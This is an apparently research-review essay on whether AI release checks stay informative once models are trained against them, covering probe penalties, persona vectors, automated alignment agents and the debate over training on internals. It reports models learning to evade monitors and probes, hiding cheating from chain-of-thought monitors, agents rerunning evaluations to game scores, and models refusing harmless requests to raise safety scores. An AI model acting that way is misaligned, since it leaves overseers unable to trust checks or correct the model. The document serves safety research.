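| Regime | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Passing models that are aligned | Expected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Training teaches evasion | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Training improves values but weakens the test | 30% | 90% | 30% | 56% | 2.1 |
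| Training improves values and every model passes | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Training makes the test misleading | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% | 1.1 |

In the fourth case the test is useless, but the developer is still better off than with selection alone. The last case is the worst, because a pass is now a bad sign. The reply's example is a proxy that rewards a model for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with a few faults would confess them and score badly, while a misaligned one could score well by never admitting any.

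The reply also disputes how much follows from the closeness of passing and failing models, because the outcome depends on how the rest of the loss scores them. If the rest of the loss favours the failing version by ten units, adding one unit in favour of passing will change little. If it scores the two about equally, one unit may be enough to push a misaligned model into passing. It also matters whether any aligned models are nearby, since training could move towards those instead.

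The formula is correct under any regime, but the developer can't use it to work out which row of the table applies. Under selection, the developer can measure the test's error rates on models whose alignment it knows. After training on the test, the developer would have to measure them again on models trained the same way, and it can't use the test to determine which of those are aligned. To justify training on a proxy, the developer therefore needs evidence from another source that the base rate has risen. Researchers have begun to look for such evidence in experiments that include a probe's score in the loss or the reward.

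### Small budgets and early checkpoints

Selection is less attractive when each attempt is expensive. With the numbers in the first row, a developer that can afford three runs has a 55% chance of getting no model that passes. It would then have to give up or release a model that failed, which has only about a 1% chance of being aligned. In the third row, the chance of three failures is 14%. A developer that can afford only one run, and will release the result either way, should care only about the share of models that are aligned before the test.

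The point about incentives is reasonable, but it holds only if the developer can't choose to delay the release. If a developer will release its model regardless of the result, the test is no longer a release gate.

Timing may also matter. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fool a test and its values may not have settled, so pushing it to pass could change what it values, whereas the same push later could teach it to pretend. The reply compares this to tests of character that work on children but fail on adults. In its example, a developer asks a weak model whether it is aligned and discards models until one answers yes. The developer then trains that model further in a way that is easier for honest models than for dishonest ones, and keeps penalising the answer no. By the end, every model answers yes, so the question is useless as a final test, but more of the models may be aligned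 than if the developer had waited to apply this pressure.

The reply cites no experiment to support this, and training early could also be a disadvantage, because later training may undo its effects. A safer version is to use the test at early checkpoints to decide which models to keep. Discarding a model halfway through training wastes less compute than discarding a finished one, and a weaker model should be less able to fake a pass.

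A developer with a good test can also use it on small, disposable runs to learn which ideas to drop. The reply considers this better than repeatedly drawing at random. Suppose that each idea produces either only aligned models or only misaligned ones. If the test's errors were independent across runs, three passing runs of one idea would raise the chance that the idea works from 10% to 99%. But the errors may not be independent, because a test that can't detect one kind of misalignment would miss it in all three runs. An idea that works on a small model could also fail on a large one.

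### Learning from each failure

Most real developers work somewhere between drawing blindly from a list and putting their release checks directly into the loss. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Sam Bowman, describes one such approach. The developer audits a model at several points during fine-tuning, using many methods in parallel, including interpretability. If an audit turns up a warning sign, staff look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. They repeat this until they find no more warning signs, or until repeated failures convince them that the approach isn't working.

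Each round of rejecting and retraining a model carries some information from the check into the training. Bowman warns that this puts a little selection pressure on the checks, so a model that passes after many rounds may be one that evades them. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks he lists could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without doing much damage, but that with only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. He acknowledges that these are guesses, and the gap between them shows how little anyone has measured. He adds that the more rounds a developer needs, the more it would benefit from introducing new checks late.

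The amount of pressure also depends on how the developer uses the failure. Bowman reported that a problem at Anthropic persisted through fairly substantial safety training until a colleague noticed that the team had forgotten to include some data it had prepared, at least partly because of a typo in a configuration file. Restoring the data hardly tailors the model to the test, because the team had meant to use it anyway. But suppose a candidate fails a scenario about deleting incriminating files, and the developer responds with 200 training examples about leaving files alone. The next candidate will probably pass that scenario, but it may be no more honest elsewhere. Trying dozens of small changes and keeping whichever improves the score applies more pressure than this kind of patching and less than adding the score to the training loss, even if nobody looks at why the change worked.

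An internal gate worsens this problem in one way. The list of features and prompts that helps the developer find the cause also helps it make a narrow change that only lowers the flagged feature's activation on those prompts. A single shift score would be less helpful for both.

The odds formula shows how quickly a pass could become weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing on the first attempt, and that each round of patching raises that chance by ten percentage points. The share of models that are aligned stays at 10%, and 90% of those still pass. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 33% on the second and 17% on the fifth. For a fifth-attempt pass to mean a 50% chance, the changes would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 36%. A developer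 might achieve that by fixing the underlying causes but not by patching symptoms, and its record of failures followed by a pass would look much the same either way.

Checks can also lack a test for the fault that matters. After the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. Adding them makes sense, but they should be most informative when first run on a new model, and a pass will be weaker evidence once their results have guided several rounds of training.

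### Automated search for fixes

A human team might go through this loop five or ten times before a release, while AI agents can do it hundreds of times. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether the company's models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the development of their successors. Earlier, in *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described an agent that fine-tunes models to remove faults such as sycophancy and political bias. Learning from each failure helped, at least on the agent's target evaluations, where it reduced failures more than methods that didn't adapt to earlier results.

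In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported the largest experiment of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, receive a score and share the result with the other agents. Altogether, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. The scores came from behavioural benchmarks, so the experiment is evidence about using a check repeatedly in general, but it doesn't show how well an internal check would hold up.

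As precautions, the researchers had a separate program do the scoring and never showed the agents the test questions. The score for each fault combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of them. The researchers also kept one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents. As a further test, they used Petri, a tool in which one AI stages conversations meant to draw out misbehaviour and a judge grades the result. They used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods before running Petri, so for those final comparisons only Petri was fully independent of the search.

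For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for Petri testing also beat the untrained models in almost every comparison. A search of this length can therefore produce improvements that carry over to tests the agents never optimised for.

Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential. When the agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model is processing), the best method closed 71% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap in one case and made the model worse in the other (−12%). Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three benchmarks for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Each team improved the score on its own benchmark, but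 on average the winning methods barely changed the scores on the others. A developer that runs an automated search against one trait vector should probably expect a similar result.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a better model. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 on Petri, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4 and the winner lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. The researchers tested only four methods for each fault and don't claim to know why the gains level off. Overfitting could explain it, and so could chance, because the best of about 150 noisy scores will usually be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points,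 the highest would on average be about 8 points above the true value.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had run the same model again hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The same trick could be a serious problem for a release gate. If measurement noise gives an unsuitable model a 10% chance of passing each time, the same model has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

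The researchers also ran two week-long searches on larger open models, this time with the Petri score as the agents' target. The easiest way to score well was to refuse more requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48 but failed a separate check because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 22. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winner stayed within the limit on refusals by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Searching hard against a fixed limit tends to produce candidates just inside it, where noise can decide whether they pass. If a gate blocks any candidate that moves the flattery reading by more than 0.065, an automated search that receives the gate's verdicts may well produce one that moves it by 0.064.

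Anthropic also reported a trial closer to a real release, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of the company's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which is impressive for a training set of about 2,400 examples. But the search had optimised Petri's score, so the 65% isn't independent evidence that the checkpoint's values improved. Anthropic acknowledges that Petri is only a proxy for real-world misalignment, and that the company didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

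Automated search increases the pressure on a check because it makes many attempts and builds on the results. It also makes repeated measurement easier, so a developer can run tests that the agents never see. The harder problem may be that agents choose their own methods, and some of those methods already use the model's internals. In the main sycophancy search, the winning method steered a copy of the model away from a sycophantic direction in its activations, then trained the model to imitate that copy. If a developer's check measured movement along a similar direction, it would no longer be fully independent of the training, even though nobody had put its score into the loss.

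## What happens when the signal becomes part of training

A developer can use a probe, a trait vector or the features from a model diff in training in four ways. It can add a penalty to the loss, subtract a penalty from the reward in reinforcement learning, use the signal to choose training data, or steer the model during training. A loss penalty and steering act directly on the activations that a release gate may later measure. A reward penalty and data selection work through the text that the model learns to write.

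### Where the gradient flows

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict example answers, and the loss measures its error. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, added a probe's reading to this loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,p\big(h_\theta(x)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $h_\theta(x)$ for its activations on the text $x$, $p$ for the probability of toxicity that the probe computes from them, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. The probe stays fixed while the weights change. For a linear probe with direction $w$, the penalty adds this term to the gradient:

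$$\lambda\,p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial h_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}w.$$

The gradient of the penalty flows back through the probe into the activations, and from there into the weights. If $w$ is (3, 4, 0), $p$ is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 1, the gradient at the activations is 0.16 times $w$, or (0.48, 0.64, 0). Moving the activations against this gradient lowers the probe's reading, whether or not the text changes. The third component is zero, so the penalty does not push the activations along that dimension, even if the model also represents toxicity there.

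In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The developer can subtract the probe's reading from the reward for an answer $y$:

$$r(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\,p\big(h(x,y)\big).$$

The usual methods then update the weights along

$$g=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$, and $\bar r$ is the average reward for that prompt. The gradient flows only through this probability. The probe's reading is just part of a number that sets how strongly training encourages each answer.

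Suppose users give a flattering answer 0.9 and an honest one 0.6, and a flattery probe reads 0.8 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Subtracting the probe's readings as a penalty, with $\lambda=1$, leaves rewards of 0.1 and 0.5, so training favours the honest answer. Without the penalty, it would favour the flattering one. Neither update contains any information about how to lower the probe's reading on the flattering answer.

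When a developer filters data, they use the signal before training starts, and no gradient passes through the probe. Steering during training adds a vector to the model's activations while it learns from its examples. This doesn't train the model to lower a score, but the vector affects what the weights have to learn.

### Direct and indirect pressure

Taufeeque and colleagues argue in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that a reward penalty puts no direct pressure on activations. If the probe reads the model in training, its reading depends on $\theta$, and the full gradient of the expected reward would be

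$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_y\Big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\nabla_\theta\,p\big(h_\theta(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

The usual methods leave out the last term, which is the gradient that a loss penalty would supply. They compare different answers, not different ways of encoding the same answer. So if rotating a feature would lower the probe's reading without changing the model's text, nothing in the update pushes the model towards that rotation.

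A critic of the paper replies that reinforcement learning is designed for problems without a usable gradient and maximises rewards anyway. Activations help determine what a model writes, and what it has written affects its later activations, so the critic regards them as part of what training optimises. If the probe misses a dishonest answer that gets a higher reward than an honest one, training will reinforce it. The critic imagines a very good probe that misses only one dishonest answer for every 10,000 answers the model writes. A run that samples a million answers would still contain about 100 undetected dishonest answers, and reinforcement learning can make rare successes common.

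Activations can also change by accident, because every update alters weights that many answers share. If such a change lowers the reading on a dishonest answer, the penalty on that answer shrinks. Its other rewards may then be enough to reinforce it, which would also preserve the accidental change.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Those who defend reward penalties concede that the pressure still exists indirectly, that a model can learn to write text that gives a low probe reading, and that activations may shift as a side effect. The critic concedes that gradient descent through a probe and reinforcement learning are different processes that can have very different results, and that long experiments are expensive. It is a mathematical fact that the usual reinforcement learning methods have no gradient term through the probe, but the kind of model that long training produces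 is an empirical question. In some experiments, models trained under such pressure have evaded the monitor.

The *Atlas* experiments are fairly encouraging. In the coding setting where models could hard-code the expected result, the researchers penalised both the probe's reading and departures from the original model's word probabilities. When both penalties were strong enough, training tended to produce honest models, which passed the tests as often as models that had no incentive to cheat. This held for all four models they studied, and the probe penalty didn't increase representation drift beyond what ordinary reinforcement learning caused. The critic objects that the runs were too short to show where the process ends. The setting also let models earn a high reward honestly, by writing working code.

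A developer can prevent the trained model from lowering the penalty through a new internal encoding by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the new model's text, but training never changes the copy's weights, so the last term in the equation is exactly zero. The trained model can then lower the penalty only by producing different text, which may or may not reflect better values.

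### Penalties in the loss

Wehner and Fritz compared a loss penalty with a less direct use of the same kind of probe. They worked with Gemma 3 1B, a small model without alignment training, and had it respond to toxic online comments. For the loss penalty, they fine-tuned it on 10,000 such comments. For the less direct method, the model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. As a baseline, they also ran DPO with pairs picked by an ordinary text classifier.

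They measured toxicity on 100 prompts. After training, they tested probes that had been held out of training and new ones fitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic answers | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same with a loss penalty | 35% | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |
| DPO, pairs from a text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
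| DPO, pairs from one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs from ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The untrained model gave toxic answers 22% to 23% of the time. After training, the rate was 35% with the loss penalty and 38% without it, a difference of only three answers on 100 prompts. The probes used in the loss became slightly less accurate, falling from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, and new probes worked about as well as before. This is weak evidence that loss penalties are safe, because the penalty hardly changed the model's behaviour.

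DPO reduced toxicity much more, and the probes lost more accuracy when a text classifier chose the pairs than when probes did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on preferences based on the probes encourages the model to keep the features the probes detect. That explanation is doubtful, because DPO used only the text of the pairs, not the activations behind the probes' scores. The difference may not replicate, because the experiment used one random seed and the researchers call the results noisy. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that choosing data with a probe ruins the probe.

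A loss penalty can also use features from a model diff, and here the evidence concerns something closer to values. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. Their search closely followed the one Wang and colleagues ran on GPT-4o. They found a small set of SAE features that could cause misaligned answers in the original model and reduce them in a copy misaligned by training on bad advice.

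They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on those features. For features that had risen in the misaligned copy, it is

$$L_{\text{block}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \max\big(0,\;z_i^{\text{new}}-z_i^{\text{original}}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the same word in the two models. A matching term covers features that had fallen. If a feature's strength is 0.3 in the original model and 0.5 in the new one, it contributes 0.04. If the new model's strength is 0.2, it contributes nothing, so the penalty resists movement only in the direction that went with misalignment.

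Averaged over six kinds of training data, one penalty strength reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, raised the rate of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points, and lowered performance on the training task by about 4%. That task was to give bad advice in one field, so the penalty largely stopped the behaviour from spreading, but the model still gave bad advice in that field. The test prompts were separate from those used to find the features, which makes the result more convincing than one based on measurements of the features themselves.

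Misaligned behaviour could return if fine-tuning went on for long enough, even with the penalty still in the loss. A gate that checked only the blocked features could then easily pass the misaligned model.

### Probe scores as rewards

The most developed attempt to reward a model with a probe comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B, meaning false claims that the model presents as fact. Checking each claim with a stronger model and web search costs too much to do throughout training, so they did it once to label examples, then trained probes to predict the labels from the original model's activations.

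One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model reconsiders it in a separate context, then maintains, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes grade the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The original model scores the reply for legibility and staying on topic, and the reward multiplies these scores by the probe's grade, so an unreadable reply gets a low reward even if the probe grades it highly. During training, the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model.

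After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure depends on the probes running alongside the model and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. It has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve what follows | 35 |
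| Corrections and retractions deal with the flagged claims | 13 |

The 10% matters most for a release gate, because a gate compares models. Much of the 35% doesn't depend on the training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of the work, reports that inserting corrections gave a 24.9% reduction with the untrained model.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't get its 10% by saying less. A blind comparison by another model found no clear preference between the trained and original models' answers. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 with this method, compared with an estimated $344,000 for checking every reward with the stronger model.

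The probes remained usable after training. The reward probes picked equally good corrections whether they were run on the original model's activations or the trained model's, although this test used a single seed. The probes that flag false claims, which had never been part of the reward, also worked on the trained model. When the trained model corrected itself within its answers, 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and they flagged 56% of the false claims.

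Goodfire attributes the success to the frozen copy, which means the model learns to write text that scores well rather than to produce activations that score well. The result is good evidence that rewarding a model for its probe score need not stop the probe from working. But it comes from one behaviour and a fairly short run, and the stronger model that labelled the examples also judged the outcome, though the researchers audited its labels by hand. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point", and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimisation could plausibly make evading the probe easier than learning the behaviour.

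Two small student projects at Stanford had less encouraging results, though neither tested a realistic release. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, whose answers a program can check exactly. Their probe for correct solutions had an AUROC of 0.98. When they trained the model with the probe's reading as its only reward, the average reading rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps, while the score from the checking program fell from 0.57 to 0.32. A run from an earlier checkpoint ended the same way.

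Using the same probe to choose the best of 16 answers from the model raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. The probe also did no visible harm in training when the students multiplied its reading by the program's score, so that a wrong answer could never get a high reward. Accuracy was then 61%, compared with 58% for training on the program's score alone, a difference they don't consider reliable. A probe can therefore be very accurate on a model's current answers and still be a poor target for training.

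The other project is closer to a release gate because it used a trait vector for sycophancy. A student trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on multiple-choice questions in which the user had stated a wrong answer. When the reward included a penalty for deferring to the user, as judged by a language model, deference fell by 4 to 7 points out of 100 in two runs. But the reading along the sycophancy vector rose slightly, by about a tenth of its normal variation, so the two measures conflicted on whether the model had improved.

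The student then penalised both the reading along the vector and the judge's score. The reading fell by more than one standard deviation, but the judge's score did not reliably improve. The vector's penalty could grow much larger than the judge's, so a different balance might have worked better. The student tried this combination only once.

That run also bears on the dispute about indirect pressure. The penalty used a copy of the original model to process the text, so no gradient passed through the vector. When the student applied the vector to the same answers in both models, about three quarters of the fall came from the text and the rest appeared only in the trained model's activations. A reward can therefore change how a model encodes text as a side effect, though a single run can't show how common this is.

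It is hard to say why Goodfire's probes kept working when the students' did not. Goodfire and the sycophancy project both used a frozen copy, so that is not the whole explanation. In the arithmetic project, the model that read the text was replaced with the latest checkpoint every round, and the probe alone determined the reward. Goodfire used more elaborate probes, extra requirements on the text, and a task where the model could earn the reward just by admitting what it didn't know.

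### Filtering the training data

After a model fails a gate, its developer may want to know which training examples caused the shift. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a way to find them, using a fault that arose unintentionally in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after DPO. The later checkpoint complied with some harmful requests that the earlier one had refused, when the request also included an instruction such as a word limit.

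The researchers collected 150 requests on which the two checkpoints differed in this way. They had the earlier checkpoint read both answers, subtracted its average activations on the refusal from those on the harmful answer, and averaged the differences to get a vector $v$. Every DPO example contains an accepted and a rejected answer, so they could score example $j$ by how closely its lesson matched the change in behaviour:

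$$s_j=\cos\big(v,\;\bar h_j^{\text{accepted}}-\bar h_j^{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

In many of the highest-scoring examples, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers removed the top 30,000 of about 378,000 examples and repeated the training from the earlier checkpoint. Harmful answers fell by 63% on 120 held-out prompts, and scores did not drop on tests of mathematics, instruction-following or needless refusal. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels instead of removing the examples reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores.

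The probe did better than a language model that rated the examples and a gradient-based method, although both beat it when the researchers removed only a few examples. Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $500 with the language model and $320 with the gradient method.

Filtering has an advantage over a penalty because people can read the flagged examples and judge whether they teach the fault. A separate language model graded the retrained model's answers, so the 63% doesn't depend on the probe's reading. But the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for. They also tried grouping examples and prompts without naming a behaviour first. One group showed that the model had become more compliant with harmful requests, but the researchers don't claim this would have been enough to identify the original fault.

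### Steering while the model trains

Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed in *Persona Vectors*, adds an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha v.$$

Adding the vector during training supplies some of the trait that the training data would otherwise teach. Suppose fitting a set of flattering answers requires a shift of 1.0 along the flattery vector, and steering provides 0.8. Training then only needs to change the weights enough to supply the remaining 0.2. After training, the developer removes the vector, which ideally removes most of the flattery too.

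Concept-ablation fine-tuning instead removes the component along an unwanted direction, replacing $h$ with $h-(h\cdot\hat v)\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1. The model must then fit the data without using that direction at the layer where it is removed. Like *BLOCK-EM*, this method aims to control what a model generalises from its examples without changing the examples, but it removes the direction rather than penalising its growth.

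*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared preventative steering with four other defences. Adding an evil vector during supervised fine-tuning prevented emergent misalignment and kept the answers coherent, but in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task at all. This is probably because the model has to write its own attempts in reinforcement learning while the vector distorts them, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies the answers.

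The best defence overall was to mix in ordinary examples that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. This method also chooses data by comparing two models, but it compares their predictions rather than their activations. A developer may therefore be able to protect a model during training and reserve its internal signals for the release gate.

A later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, shows why success on one measure isn't enough. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, trait expression reached 89% to 100%. The strongest steering left sycophancy at 28% to 76%, depending on the model, and hallucination at 70% to 95%.

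Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on how often attacks got harmful answers from the models. On a standard test, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 91% to 6% in the largest model. This improvement may largely repair damage that the fine-tuning data had done to the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects. In the largest model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while another test showed a slight improvement and a third showed no change.

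General ability and coherence hardly changed, so a developer that checked only those and the target trait would have missed these effects. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The large changes in refusal are less likely to be noise, and they fit the earlier finding that trait vectors overlap.

### From facts to values

It may be easier to train a model to be honest about facts than to change what it values. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the model writes. Suppose the model tries each question eight times. If 20% of its answers are what the developer wants, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the eight will be. If only 0.1% are, the chance is 0.8%, and training will usually have only bad answers to reinforce, some of which may still score well on the probe.

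Models can often produce the desired answer to a factual question easily. A model that is unsure of a date can say so, and models often represent their uncertainty even when they don't express it. When developers train a disposition, the right behaviour may be just as easy to produce on a given prompt, but they want it to come from a lasting preference. A model that declines power because it doesn't want it can write the same sentence as one that declines because this earns a reward. A reward based on that sentence can't favour one over the other, and a probe helps only if it reliably detects the difference.

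It is also harder to check whether training has made a model less inclined to seek power than whether it has reduced factual errors. Goodfire could look up claims on the web, both to train its probes and to count the remaining errors. Labels for a power-seeking probe usually come from instructed role-play or from models that researchers have deliberately altered, and the tests after training rely on behaviour in situations that researchers thought to stage.

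The emergent misalignment experiments are the best reason for optimism, because they involve broad dispositions and the researchers judged success by the model's behaviour. The researchers started with a well-behaved model and tried to prevent a change, as developers often do when they update their last release. Removing a disposition that the model already has may be harder. The researchers also used fine-tuning with a known harmful effect, so they could find the relevant features by letting the damage happen once. A developer making an ordinary update can't do this unless it has already had a failure to learn from.

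### The same vector at the gate

If a developer trains with one of these methods and then uses the same trait vector at the release gate, it should expect a low reading whether or not the model's values are better. A loss penalty lowers the reading directly. Preventative steering reduces the pressure on the weights to move along the vector, and filtering removes the examples that would have pushed the model that way. Each method may also have improved the model, but the developer can't tell from the reading, because it would probably have fallen anyway.

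In Tang and colleagues' hallucination experiments on Llama, the strongest preventative steering left the trait at about 95%. They didn't report how far the model had moved along the vector. But a developer who assumed the steering had worked, and checked with the same vector, could have seen a reassuring number from a model that still hallucinated almost as much as before.

Filtering training data with the vector puts no direct pressure on the model's activations, because no gradient flows through the vector. But the filtering still affects what the model learns, so the vector is no longer independent evidence at the release gate. Any fault the vector doesn't detect stays in the data, and the gate then misses it too.

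Rebuilding the vector from reworded instructions would not help much, because the vectors Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt this way pointed in much the same direction as the originals. A gate that used such a vector would mostly measure the direction the developer had already trained on.

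## Keeping a check independent of training

A developer that has used a trait vector in training needs a different check when deciding whether to release the model. Researchers disagree about whether any internal measurement should be used in training, and about how different the release check has to be from the measurement used in training.

### Which measurements a developer may train on

Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest position in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produces it or on the results of any technique for analysing that process. People use these techniques to find out whether a model is misbehaving, so if training teaches the model to defeat them, people lose that information when they most need it.

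Zvi was writing about an OpenAI paper on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that penalising signs of cheating in this reasoning helped at first, but with more training the model kept cheating and the monitor stopped detecting it. Zvi's rule goes further because it also covers activations, and experiments on training with probes have had more mixed results.

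The rule is also hard to follow completely. If a developer repairs a flaw in a training task after a monitor exposes it, the flaws that the monitor can't find remain and continue to reward cheating. OpenAI thought this might create very slight pressure toward cheating that the monitor misses, but had found no evidence of it. Zvi would worry about it more.

Goodfire became part of this dispute when it published an essay about using interpretability to shape training. Critics feared that the company would sell such methods to frontier developers. They want to keep interpretability out of training so that it can serve as a held-out test of alignment. In the forum discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, one participant suggests that Goodfire's approach may be different, because it splits a training update into components with recognisable meanings and chooses which to apply. Another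 replies that this would help only if Goodfire could interpret every component correctly, because otherwise the training pressure would move into the components that nobody understands.

Bronson Schoen, whose comments appear in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, explains why critics care more about internals than about behaviour. A developer that trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations. If it trains on the activations and the bad signs disappear, it has nothing deeper to check. Schoen also expects companies to assume that a useful method is safe until somebody proves otherwise, and he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

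Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more permissive about what developers may train on. He sees no strong reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on the chain of thought, because good behaviour in training is only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. His condition, quoted in *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, is that the developer keeps some test out of training, "and you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either". He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate for that test, and would prefer to have several such tests.

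Kokotajlo's rule would let a developer train on a trait vector and keep the chain of thought for evaluation, whereas Zvi's would forbid training on the vector. But if the developer's only tools for examining the model's internals were linear probes, and it wanted to keep one as its test, both rules would forbid training on the others. Much of the practical disagreement between the rules therefore depends on how many truly different checks a developer has.

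Neel Nanda argued in February 2026 that a ban on using internals in training would be premature. All training uses some proxy for good behaviour, and he thinks only experiments can show whether internal proxies are more fragile than others. Internals might also help developers specify things that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew it was in training. In his view, breaking one interpretability technique need not break the others, and nobody has yet shown that interpretability works well enough to be the test its defenders want to protect. He expected that adding internals to their training systems would be a lot of work for frontier companies, though another researcher replied that it would take them a few days.

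Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees that the practice deserves its bad reputation but thinks some forms could be very helpful. He has compared it to human compassion. People seem to have a built-in reward that responds to their *belief* that a friend is suffering, even when the friend is far away, and compassion usually survives a lifetime of learning. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how to build such a link into a language model, and Byrnes thinks doing so requires theory quite different from Goodfire's work.

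### Fitting the probe again during training

Nanda worries more about developers who regularly fit a new probe during training, perhaps every 100 steps, than about those who train against a fixed one. Suppose a model has three-dimensional activations, and flattering answers differ from honest ones by (3, 4, 2) on average. A fixed probe measures activations along (3, 4, 0), and a penalty in the loss removes the difference along that direction. The remaining difference is (0, 0, 2), so a probe fitted after training can still separate the two kinds of answer.

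If the developer also fits that second probe during training and penalises its reading, the remaining difference disappears. The model may still flatter people, using an encoding that no linear probe can read. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so removing every difference a linear probe can read would take many more rounds, but each round penalises whatever a probe can still detect.

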